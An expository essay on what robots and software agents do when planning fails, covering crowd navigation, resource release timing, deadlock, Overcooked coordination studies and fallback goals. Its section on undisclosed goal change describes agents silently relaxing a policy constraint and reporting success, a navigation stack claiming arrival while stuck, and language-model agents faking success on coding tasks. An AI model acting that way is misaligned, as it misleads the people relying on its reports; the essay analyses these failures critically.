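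The method first forecasts a probability distribution over paths for the robot and for each person separately. It then multiplies these distributions together and lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two people, or a person and the robot, come too close. For every pair at every moment, it multiplies the probability by 1 − α·exp(−d/2h²), where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. This factor is close to 1 when the two are far apart and falls to 1 − α when they are in the same place. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations. The most probable combination can now be one in which two people move slightly apart and the robot passes between them.

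Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, using 488 runs in which a robot had to travel six metres through a lunchtime crowd in a university cafeteria. They counted a run as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was getting out of the other's way. A planner that ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63 percent of 126 runs, compared with 19 percent of 108 runs for the full cooperative planner.

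That comparison favours the cooperative planner, because a larger share of its runs took place in thin crowds. Its results at each density imply that about 32 percent of its runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of densities as the planner that ignored cooperation. That is still only half the other planner's rate. All the autonomous planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre. An operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved.

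The planner that ignored cooperation often failed by creeping along the walls rather than standing still. A simpler planner in the same study came closer to doing nothing. It drove straight towards the goal and stopped whenever a collision seemed likely. It was always safe by design, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre it stopped advancing until the crowd thinned out. Stopping was therefore a good default if only safety mattered, but the robot might not get across the cafeteria until lunch was nearly over.

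People often make room for robots. In one of the airport clips Brown and colleagues filmed, a cleaning robot heads for a small gap in a café queue. The man at the front steps forward and the two women behind him move back to let it through, but the robot stops. One of the women makes the gap larger. The robot still doesn't go through, and eventually it turns and drives around the queue.

How far a robot can count on this depends on who is there. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated 7,488 robot runs among pedestrians. It based the pedestrians' behaviour on a language model's answers about how different people would react. It compared a robot that avoids people at the last moment, one that pulls aside early and waits, and one that expects both sides to adjust.

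| Strategy | Reached the goal | Ran out of time | Hit a pedestrian | Hit something else | Average delay to pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late avoidance | 90.3% | 7.0% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.25 s |
| Early yielding | 81.5% | 13.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 1.06 s |
| Mutual adjustment | 87.8% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 0.65 s |

Pulling aside and waiting led to the most timeouts and the most collisions with pedestrians, even though it sounds the most cautious. Mutual adjustment was best for pedestrians but led to far more collisions with walls and other objects. When the researchers put the same simulated people under time pressure, 22 percent of the comparisons of average pedestrian delay between strategies reversed. Because the pedestrians were simulated, the exact figures are a poor guide to a real street, but the results suggest that a strategy tested on patient people may do badly among people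 in a hurry.

There is still little real-world evidence from denser crowds. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot crossed a busy science museum 20 times without freezing or colliding with anyone, but the researchers chose a wide area with few obstacles, and a supervisor held the robot's handle throughout. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds come without reported tests at densities beyond those used in training.

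A robot carrying hot soup can choose its route based on what people will probably do, but it should choose its fail-safe continuation based on the worst case, including the cook not stepping aside. Nyberg and colleagues' planner does this for cars, planning for what other road users will probably do while keeping a safe response ready in case they do something else. The car can then make progress without giving up its safety guarantee, as long as a safe response exists.

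### Inaction as a reference point

Research on side effects uses inaction for a different purpose, to measure how much an AI system changes the world. The designer wants the system to do its task without breaking a vase, for example, so they subtract a penalty for changes from its reward. Measuring change requires a baseline, a state of the world to compare with the actual one.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares three baselines for measuring change. The first is the state of the world at the start, but this penalises the system for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that this baseline would give the system a reason to undo what people do. The second is the world as it would be if the system had never acted. If the system saves a vase that would otherwise have broken, the vase counts as a change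 for as long as it stays whole, so the system may have a reason to break it.

The third, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The baseline is the state that would have followed the previous state, sₜ₋₁, after a no-op. The system then has no reason to break the rescued vase later, and a no-op never incurs a penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses this baseline for that reason.

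Giving the no-op no penalty assumes that it is harmless. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that neither inaction baseline is always a safe policy. Suppose a robot has half lifted a patient, who will slip if the robot does nothing. The robot gets no penalty for letting the patient slip, but completing the lift may be penalized as a side effect.

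*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) recognises the problem and suggests a better baseline for a car, such as following the road. But it is hard to define a baseline that doesn't depend on the task. For the robot with the soup, a sensible baseline might be to put the pot down on the nearest clear surface, but that wouldn't work for a car.

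## Giving up objects, space and locks while stuck

A robot that stands still can harm people by holding something they need. While the kitchen robot keeps the pot and searches for a route to the table, the cook can't start the next dish. The harm grows the longer the robot keeps the pot and the more people need it. A safety check that covers only spills and collisions would miss this.

The same is true of other resources an agent holds. A robot that stops in front of the fridge keeps everyone else out of it. A software agent that locks a shared file and then gets stuck prevents others from saving their changes.

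An agent can often give up objects, space and locks without having a plan for its original task. The kitchen robot needs only a short plan for putting the pot down, and it may already have one, because its fail-safe continuation ends at a clear surface. But giving something up has drawbacks too. The soup cools, the cook has to pour it into something else before using the pot, and the robot may have to fetch everything again later. Unlocking a half-edited file can expose other people to unfinished work.

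### When agents wait for each other

Sometimes the waiting forms a chain. The cook is waiting for the robot, and the robot is waiting for someone to unlock the dining-room door. The delay is a nuisance, but it ends when somebody unlocks the door.

If the waiting forms a circle, it may never end. Suppose the only place the robot could put the pot down is covered by the cook's chopping board, and the cook can't clear the board until the vegetables go into the pot. Each is waiting for something the other is using, which computer scientists call a deadlock. A deadlock requires four conditions at once, so removing any one prevents it.

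| Condition | In the kitchen | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion: only one agent can use a resource at a time | There is one large pot and one usable stretch of counter | A second pot |
| Hold and wait: agents keep one resource while waiting for another | The robot keeps the pot while it waits for the counter | Release: an agent gives up what it has before it waits |
| No preemption: nobody can take a resource from its holder | The cook can't pull the pot out of the gripper | A time limit after which others may take the resource, or a priority rule that lets a higher-ranked agent take it |
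| Circular wait: each agent is waiting for the next, and the last for the first | The robot needs the counter and the cook needs the pot | Ordering: everyone claims resources in the same fixed order |

Ordering works because it prevents agents from waiting for each other in a circle. Suppose the counter is number 1 and the pot is number 2, and no agent may claim a resource with a lower number than one it already holds. The robot must then reserve a place on the counter before it picks up the pot. In a circle, each agent would be waiting for a resource with a higher number than the one it held, so the numbers would have to keep rising around the circle and also return to the first number, which is impossible.

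But ordering doesn't prevent chains. A robot that claimed everything in the right order can still stand at a locked door with the pot for an hour. The cook gets the pot back only if the robot releases it or someone takes it away. Priority doesn't help either if it only determines who gets the pot after the robot puts it down.

A time limit can work in two ways. The robot can run its own timer and put the pot down when the time is up, or the system can cancel the robot's claim from outside, as some databases do with expired locks. A robot may still be holding the object after its claim is cancelled, so people also need a safe way to take the object from it.

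### How long to hold on

If the robot puts the pot down at once, it may have to pick it up again ten seconds later, when the doorway clears, but if it never lets go of the pot, the cook could wait all evening. The robot usually doesn't know how long the blockage will last, but it can follow a rule that limits how badly it does.

Suppose the cook loses one minute for every minute spent holding the pot, and five minutes in total by putting it down and fetching it again. Let T be the number of minutes until the way clears. With hindsight, the best choice is to hold on if T is less than 5, losing T minutes, and otherwise to put the pot down immediately, losing 5. The least time the cook could lose is therefore the smaller of T and 5 minutes.

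Suppose the robot holds the pot for five minutes and then releases it. If the way clears before then, holding on was the best choice. If not, the robot loses ten minutes, five to holding and five to the release, when releasing the pot immediately would have lost only five. The rule therefore never loses more than twice as much time as the best choice.

| The way clears after | Release at once | Release after 5 minutes | Never release | Best in hindsight |
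|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 min | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| 4 minutes | 5 min | 4 min | 4 min | 4 min |
| 6 minutes | 5 min | 10 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| 60 minutes | 5 min | 10 min | 60 min | 5 min |

No other fixed release time has a better guarantee. The worst case is always that the way clears just after the robot lets go. If it lets go after three minutes, it could lose eight minutes when holding on would have lost three. If it lets go after eight minutes, it could lose thirteen when the best choice would have lost five.

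Deciding when to release a held resource is the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last has to decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. In general, the agent should let go when the loss from holding so far equals the loss from releasing. For example, if three people need a pot, they lose three minutes between them for every minute the robot holds it. If releasing the pot would lose five minutes, the robot should release it after 100 seconds.

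The guarantee depends on several assumptions, some of which a real kitchen will break:

- **Someone needs the pot from the start.** If the cook needs it only in ten minutes' time, the clock should start then.
- **The robot can put the pot down safely.** This doesn't hold for a robot that has half lifted a patient.
- **The cost of releasing is known and fixed.** If the cook fills the pot with stew, getting it back will take much longer than five minutes.
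- **The robot does come back for the pot.** Suppose putting it down takes one minute and fetching it takes four. If the door stays locked all night, an immediate release would have cost one minute, while the rule costs six.
- **A minute of the robot's time matters as much as a minute of the cook's.** If it matters less, the robot should let go sooner.

The rule also assumes that the robot knows nothing about how long the blockage will last. If it knows that the door is locked and nobody has the key, it should put the pot down straight away, but if it can see someone walking out of the doorway, it should keep holding the pot.

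The release timer must also keep running while the planner tries again. If a robot replans every 30 seconds and restarts its five-minute timer each time, it will never release what it holds.

### Why identical agents need a way to differ

Time limits can fail when two agents use the same one. Suppose one robot has the pot and needs the counter, while an identical robot has the counter and needs the pot. Both reach their five-minute limit and give up what they have. Each then takes back what it had before, and they are stuck again.

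The same thing can happen when two robots meet at a doorway wide enough for only one. Both move forward, block each other, back away and move forward again. If two robots run the same deterministic program in matching situations, they choose matching actions, which lead to another matching situation. Slight differences between their sensors or clocks may eventually break the cycle, but designers can't count on that.

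A priority rule immediately decides which robot goes first. For example, it could always be the one with the lower serial number. Both robots have to know the rule, and the one with the higher number may wait forever at a busy door unless its priority rises as it waits.

Two robots blocking each other can get unstuck by acting randomly, without any ranking. If each independently backs away with a probability of one half, there is a 50 percent chance that exactly one of them does. On average they need two attempts, and the chance that they are still stuck after ten is less than one in a thousand. A robot carrying hot soup shouldn't move at random, but it can safely randomize how long it waits before trying again.

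Independent randomness is less reliable when the agents get only one attempt. The essay *Buridan's ass in coordination games* analyses a game in which two players each choose X or Y. They get 1 point each if both choose X, u points each if both choose Y, and nothing if their choices differ. They agree on a strategy beforehand, but each then sees a slightly different estimate of u. If each player chooses Y whenever their estimate is above 1, they may well choose differently when u is close to 1.

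The essay proves that no strategy based on independent choices can guarantee a nearly optimal result for every value of u. The players should choose X when u is 0 and Y when u is 2. Because their estimates are noisy, each player's probability of choosing Y changes smoothly in between. So at some value of u, the first player chooses Y half the time, and the two players then make different choices half the time, whatever the second player does.

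A shared random number solves this. Both players compare their estimates with the same random threshold, so they decide differently only if it falls between the two estimates, which is unlikely if the estimates are close. One reader objected in the discussion below the essay that a threshold agreed in advance would work just as well unless an adversary chose u. The author replied that any fixed threshold leaves some value of u at which the players do badly, but accepted that players don't need randomness if they know how likely each value of u is.

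If the robot closer to the door goes first, two robots that are almost equally close may each measure itself as closer and both go, or each measure the other as closer and both wait. Serial numbers are a better tie-breaker because both robots read them the same way. At a doorway, random delays are good enough, because a wrong choice usually wastes only a few seconds and the robots can try again.

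People don't have serial numbers, and they may not know the robot's rule. The person often ends the standoff by giving way, like the travellers who walked around the stalled cleaning robot at the airport.

### What happened in a cooking game

Much of the evidence on agents that block their partners comes from *Overcooked*, a video game in which cooks share a cramped kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified two-player version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it for 20 points. At each step a player can move, use whatever is in front of them, or do nothing.

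The researchers recorded people playing together and trained models to imitate them. These models sometimes repeated an action indefinitely, such as walking into each other, so the researchers made a model take a random action whenever it had been in the same position for three steps. As far as they could tell, this freed the models without otherwise changing their behaviour much.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that predicted its partner's moves. It did well when its model of the partner was exact. When it planned with one human model but played with a different one, the planner and its partner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. They attribute the loops to all the agents in this experiment acting deterministically, which kept the computation manageable. They didn't rerun the planner with occasional random actions, so the experiment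 doesn't show how much those would have helped.

A default that runs only when planning fails might never run in such a loop, as with the simulated robot that kept producing paths it couldn't follow. The timer for releasing objects, space and locks should therefore also start when the agent stops making progress.

Other agents had learned by playing with copies of themselves (self-play). In a ring-shaped kitchen, they tended to expect everyone to go round in one direction. When a person came the other way, the agents collided with the person repeatedly until the person gave way. An agent trained with a human model was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when taking a plate to collect soup, but tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when carrying onions. The researchers describe these informal observations as speculative.

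They also had 60 people play with one of three kinds of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent. But this result excludes 41 games, many because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense for measuring teamwork, but a robot in a real kitchen will also meet people who stand in its way.

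Agents can also get stuck because they don't recognise the situation. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes an online demonstration of the original game in which people played with the agents. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood still in a corner, or kept putting an onion down and picking it up again. An agent that puts an object down to get unstuck therefore also needs a reason to leave it there.

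The researchers then trained new agents from a wider range of starting situations, without adding a rule about giving way. The average score with independently trained partners rose from 59 to 140 in one kitchen and from 138 to 193 in another. This suggests that much of the trouble came from unfamiliar situations, although the partners were other agents, not people.

Gessler and colleagues also built a harder version of the game, in which sometimes only one player can see the recipe. Wider training was not enough in this version. In one kitchen, agents with wider training scored an average of 165 with their training partner and −16 with others. Self-play agents relied on private signals, such as placing an ingredient on a particular counter. With an unfamiliar partner, they sometimes stalled completely or kept delivering the wrong dish.

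Even an agent that people like can block them. In *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), 36 people played eight rounds with each of four agents. The CooT agent, which uses a record of recent games with its partner to adapt to them, had the highest average score, and half the participants chose it as the best partner.

Six of the 36 nevertheless complained that CooT blocked their way, although one of them said it improved. A seventh participant said it blocked them less as time passed. One of the six described long periods when they and the agent stood looking at each other, and said it tended to wait at one pot holding a plate while the other pot stood idle. Another participant said that when they took the agent's soup, it did nothing for a while. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often any of this happened, so the comments can't show whether CooT blocked people more or less than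 the other agents.

### Programs with rules for giving way

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that play the harder version of *Overcooked* with unfamiliar partners. Each model had up to two hours and could test its program by having copies of it play together, but not with the independently written programs that would be its partners in the evaluation. The finished programs run without the language model, so anyone can read the rules they follow.

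One program, which GPT-6 Astra wrote for a kitchen called Pipeline Cook, has detailed rules for giving way:

1. If the partner is in the way and no more than two steps off, the program compares what the two are carrying. A finished dish ranks above a raw ingredient, which ranks above an empty plate.
2. The lower-ranked player gives way. If they are equal, the program gives way only when it is playing in the second of the two seats.
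3. If the conflict lasts more than three steps, the program gives way whatever its rank. It also does so if it has stopped making progress.
4. To give way, it heads for a side bay for at least four steps, plus a random delay of zero, one or two steps.

The third rule matters because the partner may follow different rules. Without it, two programs that each rank their own cargo higher would block each other indefinitely. If both use the third rule, they may give way at the same time, and the random delay makes them less likely to return at the same moment. If both draw from the same three delays, they will still pick the same one a third of the time.

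The program also handles reservations. If it sees its partner carrying an ingredient that the soup needs, it assumes the partner will deliver it and doesn't fetch another. This assumption expires 20 steps after the program last saw the partner. Without the limit, a partner who wandered off with an onion could hold up the soup for the rest of the game.

A program Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for another kitchen has something similar to the release clock. It counts the steps it has held a plate while its pot has no soup ready or cooking, and puts the plate on a counter when the count passes a limit. This count measures how long the program has had no use for the plate, whereas the five-minute rule measures how long someone else has needed the object.

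Chirra and colleagues tested how well such programs work with unfamiliar partners by pairing programs from separate runs of the same model. The table compares these cross-play scores with those of agents trained by self-play and of the best earlier method the paper reports for each kitchen. Scores can be negative because agents lose 20 points for a wrong delivery.

| Kitchen | Self-play training | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
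|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Block Grid | 31 | – | 66 | 64 |
| Pipeline Cook | 36 | – | 77 | 75 |

In Pipeline Cook, the agents trained by self-play scored 80 with their usual partners but only 36 with others. The scores of GPT-6 Astra's programs fell only slightly, from 81 with copies of themselves to 77 with programs from other runs.

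These scores don't show that the rules for giving way were responsible. The 77 is an average over six programs, and the researchers print the rules of only one. They did compare programs written in a single attempt with programs the model had tested and improved, but that comparison left out Pipeline Cook and didn't remove individual rules. One model did record the downside of a safeguard, but that safeguard concerned deliveries made without a signal. To isolate the effect of the rules for giving way, someone would have to switch them off one at a time and replay the games with the same partners.

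Every partner in the *Overcooked* tests was another program, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people. A program in the game can tell exactly what a visible partner is carrying, and it loses only a little time by stepping aside. A human cook doesn't know that a raw onion ranks above an empty plate, and a real kitchen may not have a side bay to step into.

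Ranking agents by what they carry also settles only who goes first, not whether a stuck robot should keep what it is holding. In the kitchen, it makes sense for a robot with hot soup to have the right of way over a cook with empty hands. But if the robot has nowhere to go, it can't use the right of way, and the importance of its cargo doesn't justify keeping the cook waiting for the pot.

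## Switching to a fallback goal

Putting the pot down helps the cook, but the people at the table still have no soup. The robot can do more for them if it has a fallback goal, such as leaving the pot on the counter nearest the dining room and telling them where it is. Unlike a no-op, a fallback goal needs its own plan.

### Three meanings of "fallback"

People who write robot software may use "fallback" to mean another search method for the same goal, a recovery move followed by another attempt, or a different goal. Only the last of these changes what the robot is trying to achieve.

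MoveIt, a software package for planning arm movements, uses the word "fallback" for search methods. In an example from MoveIt's *Parallel Containers*, a "Fallbacks" container tries three planners in order, all with the same target: one for straight lines, one for simple point-to-point movements and one that samples possible positions. According to *Basic Concepts*, also from MoveIt, the container moves to the next option only when the current one has used up all its candidate solutions.

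Automatic Addison's *Fallback Strategies* shows such a chain at work on a robot arm that has to reach one target from three starting situations, one of which has a box in the way. The straight-line planner solved none of them. The point-to-point planner solved two, but its path for the third went through the box, and a collision check rejected it. The sampling planner then found a way around the box. The whole search took 0.18 seconds. The user doesn't need to be told about a switch like this, because the arm still ends up exactly where they wanted it. But switching planners helps only if a valid plan exists.

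A recovery behaviour is a standard action that may remove the cause of the failure, after which the robot tries the same goal again. ROS's *move_base* describes the default sequence in an older navigation package for the Robot Operating System:

1. The robot deletes obstacles beyond a set distance from its map.
2. It turns on the spot to clear more space in the map.
3. It deletes everything outside the rectangle it needs for turning.
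4. It turns on the spot again.

The robot tries to plan after each step. If it still finds no path at the end, it treats the goal as infeasible and notifies the user.

Nav2, the package's successor, first checks whether a recovery could fix the error. If so, it works through a different list of actions, described in its *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough*: clear the maps, turn a quarter circle, wait five seconds, and reverse 30 centimetres. It tries to navigate again after each action and by default allows six retries.

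Recovery behaviours help when the map is out of date or the obstacle is about to move, but they can do harm, because most of them involve movement or throw away information. According to the ROS documentation, a related command that clears obstacles from the map could make a robot hit things. The kitchen robot could safely clear its map if it stood still until it had looked again, but turning or reversing with a full pot of hot soup could injure the cook.

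Nav2's guide also mentions that a designer can make the robot change its goal, abandoning its trip to go to its charging dock when the battery runs low. Planning failure could trigger the same kind of change.

### When a goal change looks like something else

LangGOAP, a planning library for software agents, runs functions called "stuck handlers" when the planner finds no plan. A handler can change the recorded state of the world, replace the goal with a weaker one or call a human.

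In LangGOAP's *Supply-chain disruption mediator*, an agent has to dispatch a shipment while the port is closed and the railway is under maintenance. It may use air freight only if the setting for accepting a carbon surcharge is true. The default policy sets this to false, so the planner finds no plan. The first handler changes the setting to true, the planner tries again, and the shipment goes by air.

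The program treats this as a change of state, since the goal is still a dispatched shipment. But the company wanted the shipment dispatched without the surcharge, and the agent has dropped that condition. Anyone reviewing such a system should check what each handler changes, because the agent can deliver less than people asked for even when the programmed goal stays the same.

LangGOAP's *Stuck handlers* gives a shorter example, in which an agent needs a licence before it can publish something. The handler records that the agent has the licence, and the plan succeeds. In a real system, code to obtain the licence would presumably run first. Without that code, the handler would record an excuse, "there would be a plan if we had a licence", as a fact.

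### Choosing which goals to keep

An ordinary planner accepts only a plan that achieves every part of its goal. If somebody asks for soup, bread and water and there is no bread, it finds no plan, although soup and water would be better than nothing. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) describes the same difficulty at NASA, where space telescopes receive far more requests than they can fulfil and a Mars rover can visit only a few of the rocks that interest geologists. An over-subscription planner chooses which of its goals to achieve.

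A simple method is to go through the goals in order of importance and keep each one that still fits with those already kept. Smith considers this reasonable for some satellites, but it fails for a rover because the resources needed to reach a rock depend on where the rover is coming from.

Suppose the rover has eight units of energy. From its present position, it would need seven units to take a sample at the first site, five to take a photograph there, and five to take a photograph at a second site. It can achieve two of these goals, even though any two of the figures add up to more than eight, because it has to make the four-unit drive to the first site only once. Driving there, taking the sample and taking the photograph uses 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 units. The rover could instead drive to the first site, photograph it, drive two units to the second site and photograph that, which also uses 4 + 1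 + 2 + 1 = 8.

Smith's method first solves a simplified version of the task, the orienteering problem, in which a salesman with a fixed amount of petrol tries to collect as much prize money as possible from different cities. The planner uses the solution only as a guide to which goals to try and in what order, because the simplified version leaves out details such as two experiments sharing the step of extending the rover's arm.

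Smith's planner works within a fixed budget. Van den Briel and colleagues (2004), in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, concentrate on a version called net benefit, in which the planner weighs value directly against cost. Let G′ be the set of goals that plan π achieves, u(g) the value of goal g, c(π) the cost of the plan and b the budget. The two versions are:

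- **Fixed budget:** maximise Σ u(g) over the goals in G′, subject to c(π) ≤ b.
- **Net benefit:** maximise Σ u(g) − c(π).

For example, suppose a robot can go to a shop for bread, worth 4, and water, worth 3. The trip costs 4, and each item adds 1 to that cost.

| Plan | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bread only | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Water only | 3 | 5 | −2 |
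| Bread and water | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The trip is worthwhile for both items together but not for either alone. A planner that evaluated each goal separately would reject both and stay at home. With a fixed budget of 5, Smith's version would instead fetch the bread, because it assigns no value to unspent budget.

The part of the original goal that is still achievable may therefore not be the best fallback goal. If the robot learns before setting out that the shop has no water, staying at home is better than switching to "bread only". If it learns this at the shop, it has already made the trip, and the bread is worth buying because it costs only 1 more. A designer who approves "bread only" as a fallback goal should also say when it applies.

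Keyder and Geffner published a translation in 2009 that lets an ordinary planner solve net-benefit problems. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) describes it as the method most commonly used in practice. At the end of the plan, the planner marks an optional goal as done at no cost if the plan achieved it. Otherwise, it gives the goal up and adds the goal's value to the plan's cost. The plan with the lowest total cost is then always the one with the highest net benefit. In the example, staying at home has a total cost of 7, fetching only bread 8, fetching only water 9 and fetching both 6.

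If every goal is optional, the planner will always find a plan, because giving up every goal is a valid plan. A robot that stays at home will then be recorded as having found a plan and carried it out, unless the records also list the goals it gave up.

### Limits that a new goal must respect

Planners can treat constraints as optional too. The tutorial *Planning & Scheduling with Over-subscribed Resources, Preferences, & Soft Constraints* (2008) distinguishes soft constraints, which a plan may break at a penalty, from hard constraints, which it must meet. "Arrive before the soup is lukewarm" could be a soft constraint.

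"Don't push people aside" should be a hard constraint. If breaking it carried a penalty of 100, the robot would push past the cook for any delivery worth more than 100, and a larger penalty would only raise that threshold. The designer should also prevent handlers like the one in the shipping example from changing hard constraints, since the planner itself would have obeyed the surcharge rule.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes transient goals, such as a car's destination, from invariant goals, which the car must satisfy at every moment. A fallback goal should replace only transient goals. The kitchen robot can put the pot on the counter instead of the table, but it still must not tilt the pot.

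### Agents that revise their own goals

In goal reasoning, an agent chooses and changes its goals as it works. *Towards Using Promises for Multi-Agent Cooperation in Goal Reasoning* (2022) explains that such an agent may suspend, reprioritize or abandon a goal. Suspending is useful when the obstacle is temporary. The paper adds promises between agents, so one agent can adopt a goal it cannot yet achieve if another has promised to make it achievable. If a second robot had promised to open the dining-room door in two minutes, the robot with the soup could keep its original goal.

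*Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys methods for changing a planning task, including its goals. In one example, a truck has used more fuel than expected and can no longer deliver two packages to their separate destinations. It could instead deliver only one, or unload both at a point in between.

They regard it as the main limitation of over-subscription methods that somebody has to list the permitted goals in advance. An earlier method of theirs needs no list. It searches for a new goal by weighing three things:

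- how far the new goal is from the original;
- how well it fits the actions the agent has already carried out;
- how much the plan for reaching it would cost.

None of these directly measures whether anyone wants the result. Leaving a pot of soup in the hallway gets it very close to the table, fits everything the robot has done so far and takes little effort, but doesn't help diners who can't get to the hallway. If an agent will act without asking, a list of fallback goals written in advance limits its options but also helps prevent results that nobody wants.

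### Tests for a fallback goal

Before approving a fallback goal, designers should ask whether the people who wanted the original result would accept the lesser one. For the soup, those people include the diners as well as the cook. The answer also depends on the item being delivered. They may accept soup left on the kitchen counter, but medicine left there doesn't help a patient who can't get out of bed.

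The robot should be able to reach the fallback goal from most of the states in which its planner fails. A goal that depends on the same door, gripper or map as the original will often fail when the original does. The counter is a good fallback when the door is locked, but not when the robot has lost track of where it is. Designers can test a fallback goal by collecting states in which planning failed and counting how many of them allow a plan for it.

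A fallback goal is also better if people or the robot can undo its result, because the robot may have misjudged why it found no plan. If the doorway clears a minute later, the robot can pick the pot up again. Sending a plane is harder to undo, because the airline won't turn it round when the port reopens.

An agent also needs to undo changes to the rules if they don't lead to a valid plan. In a second run of LangGOAP's shipping example, a regulatory hold on the airline rules out air freight too. The handler still accepts the carbon surcharge, the planner fails again, and the agent calls a human dispatcher. The record it passes on shows the surcharge as accepted. A dispatcher who retried from that record would be using a relaxed policy they hadn't chosen, even though relaxing it hadn't produced a plan.

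A fallback goal should include releasing whatever the agent is holding. Leaving the pot on the floor by the dining-room door would free the gripper but block the way. The counter is better, though the pot would stay full because the robot isn't allowed to tilt it. If the cook needs the pot soon, it is best left on the counter beside the stove, next to an empty bowl, even if that is further from the diners.

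Lastly, the robot must announce the change. Otherwise the diners will keep waiting for soup that is going cold in the next room.

### Undisclosed goal change

An undisclosed goal change happens when an agent achieves something easier than what people asked for and reports success. This is the main danger of fallback goals, because people can see that a robot has stopped, but a false report of success gives them no reason to check. The report may also trigger the next step, such as sending another robot to collect bowls from a table where no soup was served. It also hides the failure from the designers, who will think their planner works better than it does.

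Language-model agents sometimes fake success on impossible coding tasks, but an undisclosed goal change can also result from one number in a settings file. QQting reported such a case to Nav2's developers in issue 1683, *The tolerance of navfn_planner and bt_navigator issues when a robot is stuck*. QQting trapped a robot in one corner of a two-metre square and told it to drive to another corner. There was no valid path, but the software reported that the robot had reached its goal while it was still stuck 1.5 metres away.

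QQting eventually traced this to the planner's tolerance setting, which allowed it to accept a path that ended anywhere within 2 metres of the goal. The robot was already that close, so it could count as having arrived without moving.

When QQting set the tolerance to zero, the planner failed as it should, but the rest of the navigation software kept waiting for its result. The robot tried no recovery behaviours and couldn't switch to a new goal until QQting restarted the software. The planner therefore has to report the failure correctly, and the default action has to respond to that report.

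A tolerance can be useful when a robot can't reach its exact goal. In *Setting default tolerance on Global Planner with Move Base* (2016), emielke asked how to make a simulated robot go to a nearby free spot when its goal lay inside a known obstacle. That spot is a sensible fallback goal if it is close enough and the user knows about the change. In QQting's test, however, the tolerance was as wide as the test area, and the report of success was the same as for a real arrival.

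Nav2's *NavFn Planner* now lists a default tolerance of 0.5 metres. This default prevents a repeat of QQting's case, but not smaller versions of it. The Nav2 source code raises its specific error for an occupied goal only when the tolerance is exactly zero, so a user who allows any tolerance won't get that error.

Nav2's *AdaptiveToleranceGoalChecker* is more careful. By default, it accepts a position within 10 centimetres of the goal immediately, but accepts one within 25 centimetres only if the robot has stopped, is no longer getting closer, or has passed a finish line drawn through the goal. The tolerance therefore has a fixed limit, and the robot normally has to try for the closer position first. Even so, a user who needs the robot within 10 centimetres must be able to find out which tolerance it met.

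LangGOAP's shipping example has the same reporting weakness. After the handler overrides the carbon policy, the run ends with the status "goal_achieved" without calling a human. The final state shows that the agent accepted the surcharge, but a program that reads only the status can't distinguish this run from an ordinary success.

A better report would have a separate status for fallback goals and name the original goal, the goal the agent reached and the difference between them. For the kitchen robot, the report could be as short as "The soup is on the counter. I couldn't get it to the table because the door is locked."

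A separate program can also compare the result with the original request. In a post on the Open Robotics forum, royito55 quotes an error from software that coordinates several robots. The software reported that a robot had no path left to follow but was 2.29 metres from where it should have been. Such checks can be wrong too. royito55 suspected that the software hadn't updated the robot's position, and had to restart the schedule each time the error appeared. A disagreement between the robot and the checker is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the robot's report is false.

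Premature success can result from a software fault as well as from a tolerance set too wide. A later Nav2 update addressed a fault that could end a multi-stop trip too early when the robot passed near an intermediate point.

### Who may relax a goal

One view is that only a human should decide to relax a goal, because the planner knows what the person asked for but not why. Someone who asks for soup at the table may want a hot meal or want everyone to sit down together, and soup on the counter meets only the first wish. People also cannot always supply the missing information as numbers. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) assumes that users' preferences are hard to elicit and that no utility function can express them.

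A planner can instead leave the choice of goals to the user. As *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) argues, a planner that doesn't know which optional goals the user prefers should return every plan except those for which another plan achieves all the same goals and more. In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, the user chooses which goals the next plan must satisfy, looks at the result and chooses again.

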